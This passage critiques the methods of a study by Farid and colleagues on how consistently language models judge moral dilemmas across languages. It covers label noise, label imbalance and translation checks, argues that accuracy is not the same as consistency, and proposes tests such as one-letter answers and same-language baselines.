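Each label comes from only three people, who may not reflect the majority view on a contested dilemma. Even a model that knew the majority view perfectly would therefore score lower in a language whose speakers are more divided. Given Llama's 0.79, this is unlikely to explain scores near 0.2, but it could contribute to the smaller gaps.

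The score also depends on how evenly the labels are split between the two answers. A model that always picks the same option scores 0.58 if that option is the label 70% of the time, and 0.14 if it is the label 30% of the time. Kumar and Jurgens report an almost equal split of individual choices, but the majority labels for the 194 dilemmas could be split less evenly.

### Clustered embeddings and human labels

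Farid and colleagues embedded scenarios and plotted them in two dimensions to show that translation preserved their meaning. They sampled ten scenarios from each of three groups: those that all models got right in every language, those that all got wrong, and those that all got right only in the source language. The translations of each scenario clustered together, separate from the other scenarios.

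This is good evidence that the translations are about the right subject. But the stories in the plot cover quite different subjects, and those differences dominate it, so a missing "not" would hardly move a point. The sample is also small. Even if a perfect check had found no serious error in 30 scenarios, the true error rate could be as high as 10%. A more useful comparison would have a bilingual reviewer count the errors in each group without knowing which is which. If translation errors matter, they should be more common in the scenarios that models got right only in the source language.

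A more basic problem is that agreement with human labels doesn't measure inconsistency. It measures how well a model matches local judgments, which is also worth knowing. Suppose English and Hindi speakers reach different majority verdicts on 30% of dilemmas. A model that follows the English majority in both languages is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy is 100% in English and 70% in Hindi. A model that follows each local majority is 100% accurate in both but changes its verdict on 30% of the dilemmas.

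Farid and colleagues also compare the models' verdicts directly, which does measure inconsistency. On UniMoral, any two of English, Spanish and Russian differ in 9% to 13% of verdicts, yet the average F1 score falls from 0.75 in English to 0.57 in Russian. With one fixed set of correct answers, changing 13% of the verdicts can't lower accuracy by more than 13 points. F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy, but a fall of 18 points suggests that the labels differ between the languages, or that unreadable replies count in one measure but not the other.

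The direct comparison still lacks a same-language baseline. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that 4% to 13% of repeated runs in a single language gave a different verdict. That study used other models and dilemmas, but if the baseline here is similar, language may not explain any of the differences between the English, Spanish and Russian verdicts.

### Tests that would decide it

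The quickest test is the only one that needs no new data. Farid and colleagues could publish the share of readable replies for each model, dataset and language, then calculate the scores with and without the unreadable ones. If the Hindi scores rise to about 0.7 among readable replies, and those replies aren't confined to easy dilemmas, the format explains most of the gap.

| Test | What it would settle |
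|---|---|
| Repeat the Hindi UniMoral dilemmas with a one-letter answer in both option orders | Whether the JSON format causes the low scores |
| Ask factual questions about each Hindi dilemma | Whether models that score badly have misread the stories |
| Repeat and paraphrase the dilemmas within each language | How much of the disagreement between languages exceeds the baseline |
| Add a human translation and stories written from shared briefs | Whether the result depends on machine-translated text |
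| Collect 20 or more judgments per dilemma in each language | Whether the speakers really disagree, and how well any model could match them |

The test with one-letter answers should come first, because it takes only 5,044 answers for all 13 models (194 × 13 × 2). If the Hindi scores stay low even when the answers are readable, the factual questions become the most informative test. A difference between English and Hindi verdicts would be evidence of different values if it exceeded the baseline, appeared on dilemmas the models understood, and persisted in the human translation and the native stories.
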